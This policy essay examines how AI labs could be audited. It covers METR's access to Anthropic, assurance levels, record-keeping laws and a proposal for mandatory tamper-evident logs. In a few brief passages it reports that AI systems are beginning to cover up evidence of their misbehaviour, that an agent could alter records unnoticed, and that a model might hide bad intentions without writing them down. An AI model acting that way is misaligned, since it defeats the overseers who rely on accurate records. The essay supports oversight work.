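METR's most extensive work so far tried to measure how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. METR described its access as "unprecedented" (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026), but it did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

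METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Readers can check only part of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and say whether they affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

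Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety work and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny reports that this happened midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split. Compute accounting could have supported such a check if the log had labelled each job by purpose, although METR would still have needed a way to test the labels. But Anthropic could have withheld the log too, because cryptography doesn't give reviewers a right of access.

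Access of this kind can still change a reviewer's judgement. Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said the models might plausibly have already crossed the threshold. The reviewers had seen the private version of the report and extensive other data.

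Anthropic went further in October 2026, announcing that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), though Anthropic can still require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also mentions the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

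Reviewers with this kind of access can look for records themselves instead of asking for them, but administrators could have edited those records beforehand. A tamper-evident log would be more useful to these reviewers than to one who only receives a finished report, because they could compare its entries with the surrounding systems.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe one system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation, including its internal deployments and how it makes safety decisions.

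The last column of the table suggests how a log might help at each level and is not part of the proposal.

| Level | Status in January 2026 | What the auditor takes on trust | Possible use of a tamper-evident log |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline | Much of what the company provides | Fix the exact documents and checkpoints that the auditor received |
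| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers | Less, because the auditor sees more non-public information | Let the auditor choose which approvals, tests and configurations to inspect |
| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | Less again | Compare entries with evidence that the company doesn't control |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | No assumption that could hide a materially significant deception | The same, with strong evidence that no important event is missing |

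Brundage and colleagues say that neither the technology nor the organisations are ready for the top two levels. They recommend a research programme to make both levels feasible at a reasonable cost, and early trials at the leading companies. They are right about the technology. To rule out deception about training, an auditor would have to verify the declared runs and show that there were no others. Existing methods, including logs, can't fully do either at a leading lab.

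METR's recent work at Anthropic has some features of AAL-2, such as interviews and company-wide data, but the AAL scale applies to a whole audit, and METR examined one question.

Logs best support another of Brundage and colleagues' recommendations, that audit findings should expire. A lab can change a model or its safeguards within days of an audit, so each finding should state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. Suppose an auditor approves Heron's safeguards for a particular configuration hash. If the serving software later logs a different hash, a program can mark the finding as out of date the same day, whereas an audit published as a PDF would still appear valid.

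Brundage and colleagues also want rules to protect auditors' independence, including disclosure of financial ties and a cooling-off period for people who move between auditors and AI companies. This problem already came up during the Anthropic assessment, when one member of METR's team discussed a job with the company, received an offer and declined it. Bot Mutiny reports that METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague who had no such conflict to review that person's work.

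### Internal audit

A company's internal audit team checks whether its controls work and reports to the board rather than to the managers it examines. Its staff can see trade secrets without negotiating access, and they work at the company all year. Banks and other large companies commonly have such a team.

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team does something similar to internal audit when it critiques the company's risk reports, and METR benefited from reading the team's work. But critiquing an argument is a different job from checking whether every release had an approval. An internal audit team would also help directors, who could ask it to search the deployment records for them.

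An internal audit team could receive the log's latest hash every few minutes and store it on a system that the log's administrators can't reach. This would protect the board against an administrator who rewrites entries, but it would protect against senior executives only if they couldn't order the team to replace its copy. Outsiders would get much less reassurance, since the company would control both the log and the hash. An outside witness could store the same hash at little extra cost.

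Regular audits can also miss things, as Fina's yearly audits missed its faulty test certificates.

### What the law requires companies to keep

Laws in the EU, California and New York require AI companies to keep or produce certain records, but none requires a hash chain, a Merkle tree or any other form of tamper evidence.

| Law | Main records | Minimum retention | Who may see them | Applies from |
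|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs of the system's operation | Six months | Authorities, on a reasoned request | Originally 2 August 2026, with a later date proposed |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation on training, testing and results | Ten years under the voluntary code | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | 2 August 2025 |
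| California's SB 53 | Published safety framework and model reports, plus the text behind any redactions | Five years for redacted text | The public, except for redacted text | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | 1 January 2027 |

Article 12 of the EU AI Act is the provision closest to an audit-log rule. It requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the records must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

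Articles 19 and 26 require providers and users of these systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Six months is short for an investigation. The gap in the safeguards on Anthropic's contractor platforms lasted eleven months, so a rule like this would have allowed the earliest logs to be deleted before anyone noticed the gap.

Article 12 also covers little of what an AI lab does. It applies to high-risk systems, such as tools for screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and a lab that supplies a general model to the maker of such a tool isn't normally responsible for the tool's logs. The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model reaches the market. As passed in 2024, the Act would have applied its rules for high-risk systems to most of them from 2 August 2026, but in November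 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules until 2 December 2027 at the latest for most systems and 2 August 2028 at the latest for those built into regulated products.

**General-purpose models in the EU.** Articles 53 and 55 are more relevant to AI labs. Under Article 53, a provider must keep technical documentation up to date and supply it to the AI Office on request. The documentation describes the training process, the computing power used, and the testing and its results. Article 55 also requires providers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, and track and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

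A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they meet these duties. Signatories agree to keep model documentation for ten years and records of serious incidents for at least five. They also agree to protect the documentation from *unintended* alterations, which covers a corrupted file or a careless edit but not a test result that someone rewrites on purpose. Signatories are also expected to make somebody responsible for assurance, such as a head of internal audit.

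**California.** SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies most of its duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

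A company may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must explain the redactions where possible and keep the original text for five years. The law does not require the company to give anyone a hash of that text, so if a court asked for the original four years later, the company could supply an edited version and outsiders would have no simple way to tell. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. To prove a violation, the state may need reliable evidence of what the company knew at the time.

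**New York.** The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 went further on record-keeping. It would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and to keep those records for five years after they stopped deploying the model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the amended Act largely follows California's model. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

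### Bills before Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three federal proposals pending in early December 2026: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Under the MONITOR Act, a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so the regulator would need to know which checkpoint it had approved.

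The SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Unlike METR, which companies invite in, they would be there by law, so a company presumably couldn't end an awkward inquiry by asking them to leave. They would also be well placed to keep a log's tree heads, which they could store on a government system, though they might never learn of a project run on rented chips. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

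### The case for mandatory logs

METR's experience is the best argument for a legal requirement. METR has depended on companies' permission for access and has sometimes softened its approach to keep their goodwill. A lab that kept a tamper-evident log voluntarily could stop as soon as an entry became embarrassing. If the law required the log, an interruption would be evidence of a violation.

A regulator can demand documents after an accident, but it can't go back and collect last year's hashes. Companies therefore have to start sending hashes before anyone knows of a problem.

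An October 2026 entry in METR's *Updates* warns that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommends treating the tools that observe them as critical to security. A hash held outside the company would also expose changes an AI agent made to a record, even if no manager knew about them.

Regulators could start a mandate with the records that companies must already keep. For example, California could require a company to deposit a salted hash of the original whenever it publishes a redacted document. The original would stay secret, but the company could no longer revise it without detection. The mandate might then expand to approvals, evaluation plans and releases, and only later to a full account of every training run, which is harder.

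### Trade secrets and theft

AI labs will object that a complete record of their training runs is among the information they least want outsiders to see. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest that this concern is serious, since they removed evidence that METR considered central. A mandatory log could also be disclosed through a lawsuit or a public-records request.

Much of this worry is about who can read the log, which is separate from whether outsiders can check it for changes. The entries can stay at the lab, where a regulator can read them under a duty of confidentiality. Hashes could help even when a company insists on redactions. If METR had published a salted hash of its full assessment, a congressional committee that later obtained a copy could have confirmed that it matched the original. Until then, the public would still have had to rely on METR's judgement.

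Theft is a harder problem, because a good log lists which checkpoints matter, which safeguards have exceptions and who can approve what, all of which would be very useful to a spy. Copying the log to auditors and custodians gives attackers more places to steal it from, and those organisations may have weaker defences than the lab. METR reports in its updates that attackers stole one of its keys for using public AI models in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

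The lab can reduce the risk of theft by sending outsiders only hashes and letting auditors read the entries on its premises. But an insider could then destroy the only readable copy. Keeping more copies would guard against this but make theft easier. A reasonable compromise would be to copy only the most important entries, such as approvals and test results, and to give the encrypted copies to one organisation and the key to another, as with the weights.

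### Cost

A lab that logs a thousand decisions a day would spend a negligible amount on hashing and storage. Connecting the log to every training, testing and serving system would cost more, as would maintaining those connections as engineers change the systems. There is no good public estimate of these integration costs for a large lab. Rules that apply only above a revenue threshold, like most of SB 53's, would spare small developers these costs.

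Reading the log also takes skilled people. METR's assessment of a single question at Anthropic took roughly 28 person-weeks. Spending one minute on each of a thousand daily entries would fill two full-time jobs. Programs can check the simple rules while people read the exceptions and a random sample. A regulator would need a budget for these staff to make use of the hashes it collects.

### Paperwork that is intact but uninformative

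Companies might meet a logging requirement with thousands of unalterable entries containing only the words "review completed". METR's 2025 review partly supports this objection. In the final version, METR identified three significant problems with Anthropic's report. Two concerned the reasoning, including whether the model could hide bad intentions without writing them down, and the third was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the complexity of certain sabotage. None involved an altered record. A tamper-evident log might have supplied some missing detail but couldn't have improved the reasoning.

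Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Talk of "verifying" and "auditing" may therefore be premature. An authentic record of a test result is little help in judging risk if nobody knows what a safe result looks like.

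The objection applies much less to plain facts. An auditor doesn't need a mature science of AI risk to establish which checkpoint a team tested, how many times it ran the test, or whether a filter was on. Such facts have been in doubt in real cases, and a form with a few required fields can capture them. Regulators should therefore require hashes, dates, numbers of attempts and named approvers before they ask for narrative assurances. They should also describe a successful check only as a sign that nobody has changed the entries, because a company could otherwise present it to the public as proof that its models are safe.
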